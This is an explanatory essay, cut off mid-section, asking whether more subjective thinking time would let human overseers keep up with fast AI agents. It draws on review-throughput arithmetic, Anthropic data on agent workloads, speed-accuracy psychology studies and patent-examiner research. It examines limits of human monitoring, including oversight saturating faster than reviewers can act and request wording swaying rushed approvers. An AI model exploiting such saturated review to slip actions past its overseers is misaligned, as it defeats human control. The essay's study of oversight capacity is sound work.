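# Would more subjective thinking time help humans oversee fast AI?

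## What is the speed gap, and what would more subjective time mean?

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system does and can approve, correct or stop it. The overseer can be one person or a group. Examples include a radiologist who confirms a program's reading of a scan before the patient hears about it, a programmer who reads AI-written code before it goes live, and a safety team that watches a running system and can shut it off. An overseer has to see what the system is doing and be able to change it while the change still matters. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes both together as the ability to "oversee and intervene in actions that AI agents take" on the company's own systems.

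The difficulty is greatest with agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a language model inside software that lets it run a loop. The model plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The software can include a checkpoint where the loop halts until a person approves. Between checkpoints, the loop continues whether or not anyone is watching. Reid and colleagues list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures, meaning that work arrives faster than people can look at it.

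An obvious reply is to give the people more time. How much good that would do depends on what kind of time they get.

### Clock time, thinking time, and time that nobody uses

Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock measures it. Subjective thinking time is the amount of thinking an overseer can complete before a decision is due. People as they are now can do at most ten minutes of thinking in ten minutes on the clock, but an overseer whose mind ran twice as fast could do twenty minutes' worth. Subjective thinking time does not depend on how long the wait feels, since a bored night guard may feel that an hour lasted three without doing any extra thinking.

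An overseer can therefore gain subjective thinking time from a later deadline or from a faster mind. But good decisions also depend on information that takes time to arrive however fast the overseer thinks, such as a colleague's reply, the result of a test run or the growth of a cell culture. Moving the deadline from ten minutes to twenty adds as much thinking time as doubling the speed of thought, and it also lets more of this information arrive before the overseer has to decide.

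Time allowed is how long a reviewer may spend on a case, and time used is how long the reviewer actually spends. A manager can allow ten minutes per case and find that staff use forty seconds, because reviewers sometimes stop reading what they approve. An experiment that extends a deadline changes the time allowed but may not change the time used. If the time used stays the same, a finding of "no benefit" would be very little evidence about the value of thinking.

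### Three gaps that pass for one

People who say that AI is faster than its overseers may have any of three things in mind.

One kind of speed gap is sequential, where a single agent gets through a chain of dependent steps faster than a person could follow. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, a programming agent. In its median work step, the agent ran for about 45 seconds without human intervention. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

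Another factor is the number of copies. Once a model exists, its owner can run a thousand instances at once, which nobody can do with a trained human reviewer. Each chain of reasoning takes just as long, but someone now has a thousand of them to review.

An AI may also differ from its overseer in ability, taking steps that the overseer would not have thought of and cannot easily judge. Whether enough time can make up for that is a separate question from speed.

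Developers can trade these against one another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that developers can use extra computing power to run more copies or to give each copy longer serial reasoning, and can put better training into fewer but smarter models. Based on the trends of early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the number of AI instances at a near-frontier level could grow about 25-fold a year, from a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain in hardware. They estimated that human research effort grows about 4 per cent a year. The AI estimate assumes that developers use all their gains to run more copies, which they don't. Still, if a scheme closes one gap, the AI's owner can widen another.

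### Why clock speed is a poor measure

People often estimate the speed gap by comparing processors with neurons. The chips that run language models operate at one to two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second. By that ratio, the machine appears to think millions of times faster than a person.

A processor's clock rate is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes a full pass through the network. A pass requires roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use, so a model with 100 billion active parameters does about 200 billion operations per token. Thousands of arithmetic units share this work, but the chip must also fetch the parameters from memory, which often limits the speed more than the clock does. The model also can't begin the next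 token until it has finished the last one. As a result, hardware that runs at more than a billion cycles a second typically produces tens or hundreds of tokens a second. A neuron's firing rate is a similarly poor guide to how fast a person thinks, because tens of billions of slow neurons work at once.

Tokens per second is a better measure, but it is also misleading. One model may write 500 tokens before choosing an action, and another may write 50,000. An agent also spends time waiting for databases and test runs, and generating text faster doesn't shorten those waits. For oversight, the useful comparison is between how long an AI takes to finish a piece of work to a given standard and how long a person takes to check it, both measured in wall-clock time.

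A model that writes 60 tokens a second produces 2,700 words a minute, at three quarters of a word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute is about eleven times slower. If the model wrote continuously through a 45-second work step, it would produce about 2,000 words, which would take the person eight minutes to read. An elevenfold gap is a serious disadvantage, but it is far smaller than a millionfold one. The size of the gap affects which remedies are conceivable, because nobody is going to make a human overseer a million times faster.

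### The arithmetic of review

Suppose n reviewers face L actions an hour, and each action needs one person's approval. Together, the reviewers have n hours of attention to give each hour, so they can spend an average of n/L hours on each action. Ten reviewers facing 600 actions an hour would have one minute for each.

The one-minute figure is an upper limit because it leaves out breaks, the time lost switching between cases, and the time it takes to recall what the agent was trying to do. If two people must sign off on each action, each has thirty seconds instead of a minute.

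Let s be the reviewers' speed of thought, where 1 is an ordinary person's speed. The subjective thinking time per action is then s × n/L. Doubling s gives reviewers the equivalent of two minutes per action. If the volume then rises tenfold, to 6,000 actions an hour, they have 2 × 10/6,000 of an hour, or twelve subjective seconds, per action. That is less than the minute they had at normal speed before the volume rose. To keep that minute, they would have to think at ten times normal speed.

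The growth estimates from MacAskill and Moorhouse can go into the same formula. If the number of actions grew 25-fold in a year while the number of reviewers grew by 4 per cent, the minute would shrink to two and a half seconds. This is only an illustration, since many AI instances would be doing work that nobody needs to approve one action at a time, but it shows that the change would come almost entirely from the number of actions.

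When a proper review takes longer than n/L, the reviewers fall behind. Suppose each action needs three minutes of review. Ten reviewers can then clear 200 of the 600 actions that arrive each hour. The speed mismatch, the ratio between how fast the AI produces actions and how fast the overseers can review them, is three to one. The backlog grows by 400 actions an hour and reaches 3,200 after an eight-hour shift. Either the AI stands idle until the reviewers catch up, or actions go through without review, or the reviewers spend less time on each case than it needs. An organisation that doesn't deliberately choose one of these will get some mixture of them.

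One way around this arithmetic is to send only some of the actions to a person. If one action in twenty goes to review, the ten reviewers have twenty minutes for each. Effective oversight then depends on what selects those actions. In software, automatic tests can do a fair part of the selection because, as Reid and colleagues note, programs can verify the output and errors surface quickly. They contrast this with law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. Reviewers' time is much harder to save there.

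### Nine hundred agents and nineteen reports

A search that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows the scale involved. It looked for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the scientists' part as "only high-level direction". The run lasted 21.5 hours without human input and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens, according to Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026). One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went.

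If all 949 sessions had run for the full 21.5 hours, they would total about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten working years for one person at 2,000 hours a year. This is the highest figure the data allow, because sessions that opened partway through must have been shorter. The token count gives a lower estimate: at 60 tokens a second, 215.6 million tokens would take about 1,000 hours to write, plus any time the agents spent waiting on searches. The run may therefore have involved between half a working year and ten working years of machine activity.

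On either estimate, an overseer would struggle to read the whole record. If all those tokens were readable text, reading them would take about 10,800 hours, or more than five working years, for a run that lasted less than a day. Thinking twice as fast would cut that to under three years.

The agents scored 3,564 candidate protein families and filed 19 reports for human review. Over the 21.5 hours of the run, a single reviewer would have had more than an hour for each report, which is enough time at that last stage. Time was short earlier, when the agents discarded thousands of candidates that no person examined. Wrongly discarding a candidate in a search like this one means missing a discovery, but in other settings it could mean missing a warning.

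The find shows how hard it is to predict where an overseer should look. Constantin reports that it came from a side path. An agent reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature. Someone spot-checking the main line of the search could easily have missed it.

### How people who work with agents spend their time

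*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, reports that by August 2026 agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Agents' hours had drawn level with employees' only in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1.

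*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the company counted the hours. Agent hours cover only interactive sessions that employees started themselves. They include the combined time of any sub-agents working within a session and exclude waits of more than thirty minutes. Human hours are headcount times forty. The count leaves out agents running in the background without an employee in the session, so the six-to-one figure probably understates the amount of machine work.

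Agents spent about 80 per cent of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. This is the backlog from the arithmetic above in its safest form, because the agent sits idle instead of continuing without review. Some of the waiting is for the next instruction rather than for review, and a session left open over lunch presumably looks much the same in the logs. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy is important to the business. A company that decides it is important will want to shorten the wait, and the easiest way to do that is to ask people for fewer approvals.

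The company estimated how long an employee would need to read the text its agents produced in a week, assuming 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department, and the last column below shows how doubling speed would change them.

| Department | Hours to read one week of agent output | Hours at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 6 |
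| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 13 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 21.5 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 212 |

An engineer who read twice as fast and never slept would still fall behind, because a week has only 168 hours. One who read ten times as fast would spend an entire normal working week reading. Doubling reading speed would help the lawyers much more, cutting their reading from 26 hours, which is most of a working week, to a manageable 13.

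These numbers are rough. The gap is smaller to the extent that much of what an agent writes is intermediate work nobody needs to see, but larger when a person has to decide whether a piece of code is safe, which is much slower than reading at 250 words a minute.

What Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 per cent of employees' interactive sessions. This is the nearest figure to the share of the day spent checking agents rather than doing the work directly, but it measures sessions, not hours, and the category includes more than checking. According to Park, an automatic classifier went through 2,000 sampled one-line chat summaries and marked those about writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning and reviewing for other agents, monitoring agent pipelines, or documenting ways of working. Infrastructure teams had the highest share, at 29 per cent.

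Some of this effort goes into working out what deserves attention. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared the agents to small children, for whom an unopened juice box is as much of an emergency as a cut finger. The formula n/L gives every action equal weight, but real reviewers have to identify the important actions before they can spend extra time on them, and doing so uses up some of the time they have for review.

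By Anthropic's own measures of code quality, the shortage of reading time has apparently done no visible harm. Park reports that agent-written and human-written code had similar rates of deletion and reversal, comparing work that the same person had committed in the same month and directory. The comparison is sensible, but a team deletes or reverses code when someone has noticed a fault in it, so these measures mostly miss faults that nobody has had time to find. Anthropic is also studying itself here and has not released the underlying data.

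### A century in a decade

Governments have a version of the same problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine every scientific, technical and political development from 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the first moon landing in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles in Cuba, begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

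The argument depends on uneven acceleration, with technology moving ten times faster while people think, talk and learn at the old pace. If people sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, and there would be no problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent case in which the century takes its usual hundred years, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This leaves wall-clock time unchanged but removes nine tenths of subjective thinking time.

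They support the point with a remark by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the deliberations. He believed that if the group had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement, in hindsight, about what would have happened, but it deserves some weight because he knew which options people had favoured at the start.

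We can't tell from the remark which kind of time helped. The thirteen days gave Kennedy's advisers time to argue and change their minds, which is subjective thinking time. They also gave reconnaissance aircraft time to bring back more photographs, and Moscow time to reconsider and write. Advisers who thought ten times faster could have held all the original meetings in 31 hours, but with fewer photographs and letters to consider, unless those had also arrived faster.

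MacAskill and Moorhouse think that something like the compressed decade is likely to happen, and that AI will drive it. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance much faster than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. A regulator waiting on a two-year clinical trial would still have two years to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI advisers could help a good deal, but they expect the speed of human brains and institutional schedules to keep limiting good decisions.

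An overseer can get more time per decision in three ways, each of which changes a different term of s × n/L. Slowing the AI lowers L, the number of actions that arrive in an hour. Speeding up the human raises s. The extreme case is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, which could in principle run faster than the original. Slowing the AI and speeding up the human are both forms of speed matching, because they bring the two rates closer together. The third way is to raise n by dividing a hard question among many people, or AI imitations of them, who each think briefly about a small part of it. Any of the three could be expensive, and none would help much unless people judge better when they have longer to think.

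## Do people judge more accurately when they have more time?

People usually judge better with more time, but each extra minute tends to help less than the one before, and some errors persist however long people think. Faster judgements tend to contain more errors, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces its first demonstration for choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length, asked which was longer, and found that their accuracy varied systematically with how long they took. Researchers have since found the same trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

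### How evidence adds up

Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether blurred drone footage shows an intruder. Each glance gives a little evidence that is right on average, but any single glance can mislead. The reviewer's answer is largely luck after two or three glances, but most of the random errors cancel out over two hundred.

The drift-diffusion model is the standard mathematical version of this idea. The reviewer keeps a running total of evidence that starts at zero. In each short interval dt, the total moves v × dt toward the right answer, plus random noise with variance Ďƒ² × dt. The drift, v, is the rate at which useful evidence builds up, and σ is the amount of noise. After t minutes, the total follows a normal distribution with mean vt and standard deviation σ√t. If the reviewer must answer then and picks the answer on the same side of zero as the total, the chance of being correct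 is Φ(v√t/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The formula contains √t because useful evidence grows in proportion to t, while noise grows in proportion to √t.

*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (Srivastava, Surana and colleagues, 2013) uses this formula to calculate how long a human operator should spend on the evidence a drone brings back from each region. The table gives the chance of a correct answer for three kinds of evidence, with t in minutes.

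| Time | Useful evidence (v/σ = 0.5) | No evidence (v = 0) | Misleading evidence (v/σ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 minute | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| 4 minutes | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| 16 minutes | 98% | 50% | 2% |

When the evidence is useful, the first minute of thinking raises accuracy from 50 per cent, which is chance, to 69 per cent. The twelve minutes between the fourth and the sixteenth add only 14 percentage points. Doubling the reviewer's speed of thought raises accuracy after one minute of clock time from 69 to 76 per cent. Doubling v instead, for instance by giving the reviewer clearer footage, raises it to 84 per cent. Getting the same gain from time alone would take four times as much thinking.

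When v is zero, more time doesn't improve accuracy. A manager who can't read a programming language will judge code written in it no more accurately after an hour than after a minute. When v is negative, more time makes an error more likely. An auditor who studies skilfully forged accounts will keep finding things that add up. The running total of evidence also moves further from zero in the wrong direction, so the auditor seems to have more and more reason to feel sure.

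Real caseloads include both cases where more time helps and cases where it hurts. If 80 per cent of cases have a drift of 0.5 and 20 per cent have a drift of −0.5, overall accuracy is 61 per cent after one minute, 70 per cent after four and 79 per cent after sixteen. It never passes 80 per cent, because with more time the reviewer gets closer to judging every case in the first group correctly and every case in the second incorrectly.

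Accuracy can also level off because the evidence runs out. The formula assumes that every minute brings new evidence, but someone looking at a single photograph has soon seen everything in it. *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017) models how accurately people find a target in an image as a curve that rises steeply with time and then levels off at a maximum. Once it levels off, searchers need a better image to become more accurate.

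The formula covers a reviewer who must answer when the time is up. In the other standard version of the model, people choose when to stop. They answer once the running total reaches a threshold, and a person in a hurry sets the threshold low. Extending the deadline doesn't affect anyone who has already reached their threshold, which is one reason people may not use the extra time they are given.

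This makes response times misleading as evidence. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat*, discuss reports that when people judge the direction of moving dots, their slower answers are less accurate than their quick ones. This is probably because drift, the rate at which evidence accumulates, varies between trials, so harder cases take longer and still produce more errors. Comparing people with one another gives the opposite pattern. In *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads*, people who took longer on average were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.57. Neither result shows how the same person would do on the same case with a later deadline, which can only be tested by changing the deadline.

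### Lifting a harsh deadline

When people have very little time to decide, slightly more time can make them much more accurate. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, volunteers answered simple visual questions in about 498 milliseconds when the experimenters stressed speed and about 593 milliseconds when they stressed accuracy. With the extra time, the error rate fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

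The effect is much smaller when averaged over many kinds of task. *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance* (Szalma, Hancock and Quinn, 2008) combined 827 effect sizes, which are standardised measures of the difference between two conditions, from 125 references. Overall, time pressure did slight harm, making people faster but less accurate on both perceptual and cognitive tasks. The few studies of physical tasks gave no clear result on accuracy. The effects also varied a lot between studies, as one would expect if some deadlines cut people off and others barely affected them.

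*Ubiquitous Working*, an experiment on where people work best, found a typical small effect. Participants scored 18.6 for accuracy on a calculation test without time pressure and 17.2 with it, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. Time pressure also made them calculate faster, but it had no detectable effect on the experiment's other measures of decision-making and concentration.

When people rush, even the judgements that aren't guesses can become less accurate. The psychologist Swensson set a harder discrimination task and removed the likely guesses from the data, and accuracy still rose and fell with response time. This counts against an early theory, described by Heitz, that people under pressure simply guess on some trials and judge the rest as carefully as ever. If that theory were right, hurried reviewers could mark their guesses for someone to recheck. But if their other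 judgements also get worse, they have no obvious way to tell which of those to mark.

Deadlines also reduce accuracy more when people are stressed. In *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026), 42 people gave a mock job pitch to two unsmiling "experts" in lab coats, then did mental arithmetic aloud and had to start again after every mistake. They also made 72 decisions about whether any combination of items could reach a target value without exceeding a bag's weight limit. On another day they did the same without the stressful parts. Stress had little or no effect on decisions made without time pressure, but with time pressure it lowered accuracy by five percentage points on average. Where the right answer was yes, accuracy fell from 83 to 57 per cent.

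Those two figures differ because stressed and hurried people answered "no" more often, which doesn't reduce accuracy when "no" is correct. An overseer with the same bias would block many harmless actions but might still stop the dangerous ones. The result needs replicating, because Doroc's team had not planned to look at stress and time pressure together. They did so after noticing that participants ran out of time on about a third of their decisions, which were probably the harder ones.

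Rushed overseers can't be relied on to err on the side of caution, either. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) pooled 213 effects from 83 papers with 65,574 participants. Time pressure was associated with more risk-taking in 38.5 per cent of the effects and less in 61.5 per cent. The results differed partly because the studies were set up differently. For example, people leaned towards caution when the time limit was vague and when they had read about a risk instead of experiencing it.

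In the pooled data, framing an outcome as a loss made people more cautious, but *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* reports that hurried participants took more risks when facing losses and fewer when facing gains. If wording can affect hurried people's choices this way, whoever writes an approval request has some influence over the answer.

People feel better under less time pressure whether or not their answers improve. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, people answered medical questions with a search engine, and easing the time pressure from high to low raised their confidence by 46 per cent and cut their reported stress by 42 per cent. An overseer's feeling that they had enough time is therefore weak evidence that the time was sufficient.

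### From seconds to minutes

Most of these experiments compare a rushed judgement with an unhurried one. A slower AI or a faster mind would give an overseer something closer to extra time on a deadline that is already comfortable. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected data on both kinds of added time in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. The researchers, from Oxford and the organisation Ought, wanted AI systems to learn from people's considered judgements, which are expensive to collect, so they tested whether quick judgements could stand in for most of them.

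Participants did two kinds of task. In the first, they made estimates without looking anything up. For example, they might have to judge whether the weight in pounds of $600 in quarters, multiplied by the area of Canada in square miles, is less than 328 million. Few people know that offhand, but they can work it out. The 2,400 coins weigh about 30 pounds and Canada covers nearly four million square miles, so the product is around 116 million. In the second task, participants judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could use a search engine. Professional fact-checkers had already ruled on each statement.

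On the estimation questions, participants gave a probability after 15 seconds, then had 60 more seconds to revise it, then another 180. For the political claims the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or eight minutes in all. Participants could always move on early. Evans and colleagues scored each answer by squared error, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). An answer of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. An answer of 90 per cent scores 0.01 when the statement is true and 0.81 when it is false, so confident wrong answers are penalised heavily.

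The volunteers joined through social media and were interested in improving their judgement. They gave 18,577 judgements on the estimation questions and 7,974 on the political claims. Many first answers were 50 per cent and moved towards 0 or 100 per cent with more time. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but Evans and colleagues write that the differences were "not as large as we had hoped".

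Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* reports a pilot with paid online workers. On the estimation questions, the average of the quickest judgements (within 5 seconds) was right 59 per cent of the time, and the average of the slowest (within 320 seconds) was right 79 per cent of the time. For the political claims, accuracy rose from 56 per cent within 20 seconds to 65 per cent within nine minutes.

Those gains are smaller than the drift-diffusion formula predicts. If evidence had kept arriving at the rate implied by the first answers, accuracy would have reached about 97 per cent on the estimation questions and about 78 per cent on the political claims. The comparison is rough because it uses averages over many people, but the shortfall is large. One cause is that most participants in the pilot stopped well before their time was up. Their opinions also settled: on the political claims, 12 per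 cent of judgements crossed from one side of 50 per cent to the other in the second period, but only 5 per cent did in the last.

In the pilot, squared error tended to fall with more time on the estimation questions, but only for the more accurate participants. It tended to rise on the political claims. People were right somewhat more often, but their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Even the best fifth of participants stopped improving on the political claims after about 200 seconds.

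The 20-point gain on estimation may overstate the benefit of thinking longer. Evans and colleagues switched from paid workers to volunteers for the main study because they struggled to find an incentive that rewarded effort without tempting people to look up the answers. Looking up answers takes time, so anyone who did it would have made the slow judgements more accurate than thinking alone could.

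### Predicting the slow answer from the fast one

Evans and colleagues then tried to predict each person's slow judgements with machine learning. In the hardest version, they hid 97 per cent of the slow judgements in the training data, so the program had to rely mostly on fast ones. On the estimation questions, predicting 50 per cent every time gave a squared error of 0.138. A regression based on other people's answers to the same question reduced the error to 0.098 with all the slow judgements available and 0.114 with most of them hidden. On the political claims, the regression's errors were 0.123 and 0.127, against 0.137 for always predicting 50 per cent. Fast answers therefore helped somewhat to predict slow ones, but not much on the political claims, where the slow answer depended on research. The regression ignored the wording of the question and the identity of the person, yet it beat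 the neural networks, which had been expected to do well.

One of the comparison methods predicted that everyone would end up at the true answer with complete certainty, so its error also measures how far the slow judgements were from the truth. That error was 0.216 for estimation and 0.242 for the political claims. After up to eight minutes with a search engine, the volunteers scored only slightly better than if they had answered 50 per cent to every question.

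Evans and colleagues acknowledge several problems with their data. The fast and slow judgements were too similar to make a good test. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, which made it hard to separate skill from luck, and the best two thirds of participants may not have differed in skill. Many questions were so easy or so hard that thinking made little difference. They recommend tasks that require participants to do more research and in which each bit of work improves the answer a little, since people are reluctant to put in effort that probably won't help. These problems limit what we can conclude from the small gain, particularly about time that participants had but did not use.

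### First answers and second thoughts

Other experiments directly test whether reflection corrects mistakes. People answer a problem at once, then see it again and take as long as they like. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, ran four such experiments using problems in which a tempting answer conflicts with the correct one. One type of problem describes a person picked at random from a group of 995 I.T. technicians and 5 boxers as "strong". The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers make a technician far more likely. The other type asks whether a conclusion follows logically from two premises, when a believable conclusion might not follow.

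To prevent deliberation before the first answer, two of the experiments gave participants only three seconds, about as long as other people had needed just to read the problem and click. Two had participants keep a pattern of dots in memory while they answered. The results hardly differed between experiments, and the table gives the averages.

| First answer, then final answer | Group-size problems | Logic problems |
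|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |

After reflection, people corrected about 15 per cent of their wrong first answers on the group-size problems and 11 per cent on the logic problems. They also changed some right answers to wrong ones, so the net gain was about seven percentage points on the group-size problems and two on the logic problems. Most people who finished with the right answer had started with it. Each problem had only two options, so some of those right first answers must have been lucky, but Bago and De Neys found that people gave them quickly and with high confidence, which doesn't look like guessing.

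Part of the problem is that people who are confident in a wrong answer often see no reason to keep thinking. The Psychologist's summary of these experiments reports that participants who were less sure of their first answer spent longer on the second and were more likely to change it.

In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (2024), Meyer, Attali and colleagues gave 4,407 people eight trick questions. One was about a drill and a hammer that cost $330 together, where the drill costs $300 more than the hammer. Two thirds said the hammer costs $30, but it costs $15. Later the researchers told participants which of their answers were wrong and let them try again. The average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, so people fixed fewer than a quarter of their errors even when they knew where the errors were.

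Repetition doesn't do much to correct wrong answers either. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people fifty problems with the same structure as the drill and the hammer, allowing five seconds for a first answer and unlimited time for a second. Thirty-eight people (61 per cent) got both answers mostly wrong throughout. Accuracy on matching problems without the trick was 99 per cent, so they were not just clicking through. Fourteen people gave a correct final answer to the first problem and mostly stayed correct.

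The remaining ten began with wrong answers and then understood their mistake, always before the twentieth problem. In most cases, one successful reflection was enough, and afterwards their instant answers were mostly right too. This doesn't fit the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the right answer accumulates gradually, because these people had been accumulating the wrong evidence until they understood their mistake. If an overseer sees the same kind of case hundreds of times, thinking longer about an early one could improve all the quick decisions that follow. An experiment that measures time and accuracy case by case would miss this benefit.

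People who are inclined to reflect make only slightly better decisions than people who aren't, which suggests that reflection is not a strong general remedy. *Thinking Styles and Decision Making* (Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues, 2016) combined 89 samples totalling 17,704 participants and found a correlation of 0.11 between a reflective style and good decisions, which accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in performance. The correlation was stronger on tasks that suit careful thought and weaker under time pressure, so reflective people seem to need time to gain their advantage.

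The two-answer studies are also harsh tests, because researchers chose problems that tend to mislead people. Bago and De Neys paid their participants 30 or 50 cents, and little depended on their answers. Patent examiners and chess players have years of training in the problems they face and good reasons to get them right, so an extra minute may help them more.

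## What happens when professional reviewers get more time?

Patent examiners decide whether an invention deserves legal protection, which puts them in a position much like that of someone overseeing an AI system. US law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner must find grounds to refuse it and set them out in writing. An examiner who runs out of time without finding any must grant the patent. A rushed search that misses a fault therefore leads to approval, just as a thorough search that finds none does.

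A patent examiner spends an average of about 19 hours on an application, although the whole process can take several years. In those hours, the examiner reads the application, searches for "prior art" (earlier patents and publications relevant to the invention), compares the two, writes up any rejection and answers the applicant's arguments.

### Following examiners through their promotions

Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied what happens when those hours shrink. The Patent Office sets an examiner's time allowance by the field of the invention and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10 to 15 per cent, presumably because a proven examiner should need less time. The allowance roughly halves between GS-7, near the bottom of the scale, and GS-14.

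Simply comparing senior examiners with junior ones wouldn't isolate the effect of time, because lenient examiners might be more likely to stay in the job or win promotion. Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared each examiner with the same person at other grades. They collected the records of 1.4 million applications that the Office had decided by July 2012, and used freedom-of-information requests to find out the grade and years of service of about 9,000 examiners. Their basic model is:

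chance of a grant = examiner's baseline + effect of the calendar year + effect of the examiner's grade

The baseline accounts for an examiner's lasting leniency, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect the whole Office. The grade effect then measures how much more often the same examiner grants patents at, say, GS-9 than at GS-7.

The comparison is valid only if examiners receive similar applications before and after promotion. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within teams of eight to fifteen examiners covering the same technology. As a check, the researchers looked at the share of applications from large organisations, which examiners can't influence. That share rose a little between GS-7 and GS-11 and then stayed flat.

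The table shows the hours allowed for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the average changes across all fields. The changes are in percentage points relative to GS-7.

| Grade | Hours allowed (AI applications) | Grant rate | Share of cited prior art that the examiner found | Share of patents renewed after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – | – |
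| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | −1.3 | +0.9 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | −2.9 | −3.3 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | −3.7 | −8.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | +16.1 | −4.0 | −15.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | −4.0 | −21.7 |

Examiners granted 68 per cent of applications. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if all examiners were allowed as many hours as those at grade GS-7, the grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. Their data cover the hours examiners were allowed, not the hours they used, but examiners' decisions changed when the allowance was cut, which would not have happened if they had been ignoring it.

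Examiners also seem to have searched less. They found about 55 per cent of the prior art cited on an average patent, and the applicant supplied the rest. The examiner's share fell by four points between GS-7 and GS-14, though this measure is crude because it covers only applications that became patents. Rejections for obviousness also fell as a share of all rejections, by 4.4 points from an average of 45 per cent. These rejections are especially slow to prepare because the examiner usually has to piece together several documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, whereas a single earlier document describing the invention is enough to show that it isn't new.

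### Were the extra patents mistakes?

A higher grant rate doesn't prove that examiners became less accurate, because junior examiners might have been refusing too many applications. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly, and they test this by checking whether owners renewed the patents. Owners have to pay to renew, so they tend to abandon worthless patents. As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of their patents that owners renewed fell by 22 percentage points at four years and by 42 at eight.

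The fall in renewals at eight years is too large for the extra patents alone to explain. If the grant rate rose from about 54 per cent at GS-7 to 73 per cent at GS-14, about a quarter of the patents issued at GS-14 were extra ones. Even if owners had abandoned all of them, the renewal rate would have fallen by about 26 points at most. Something else must also have lowered renewals, so the renewal figures are weak evidence about the effect of time.

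Citations from later patents, another sign of a patent's value, changed much less. They rose between GS-7 and GS-11, then fell by about 6 per cent between GS-11 and GS-14. This is consistent with the extra patents being worse than average, but we can't infer from it how many were invalid.

### What else changes at promotion

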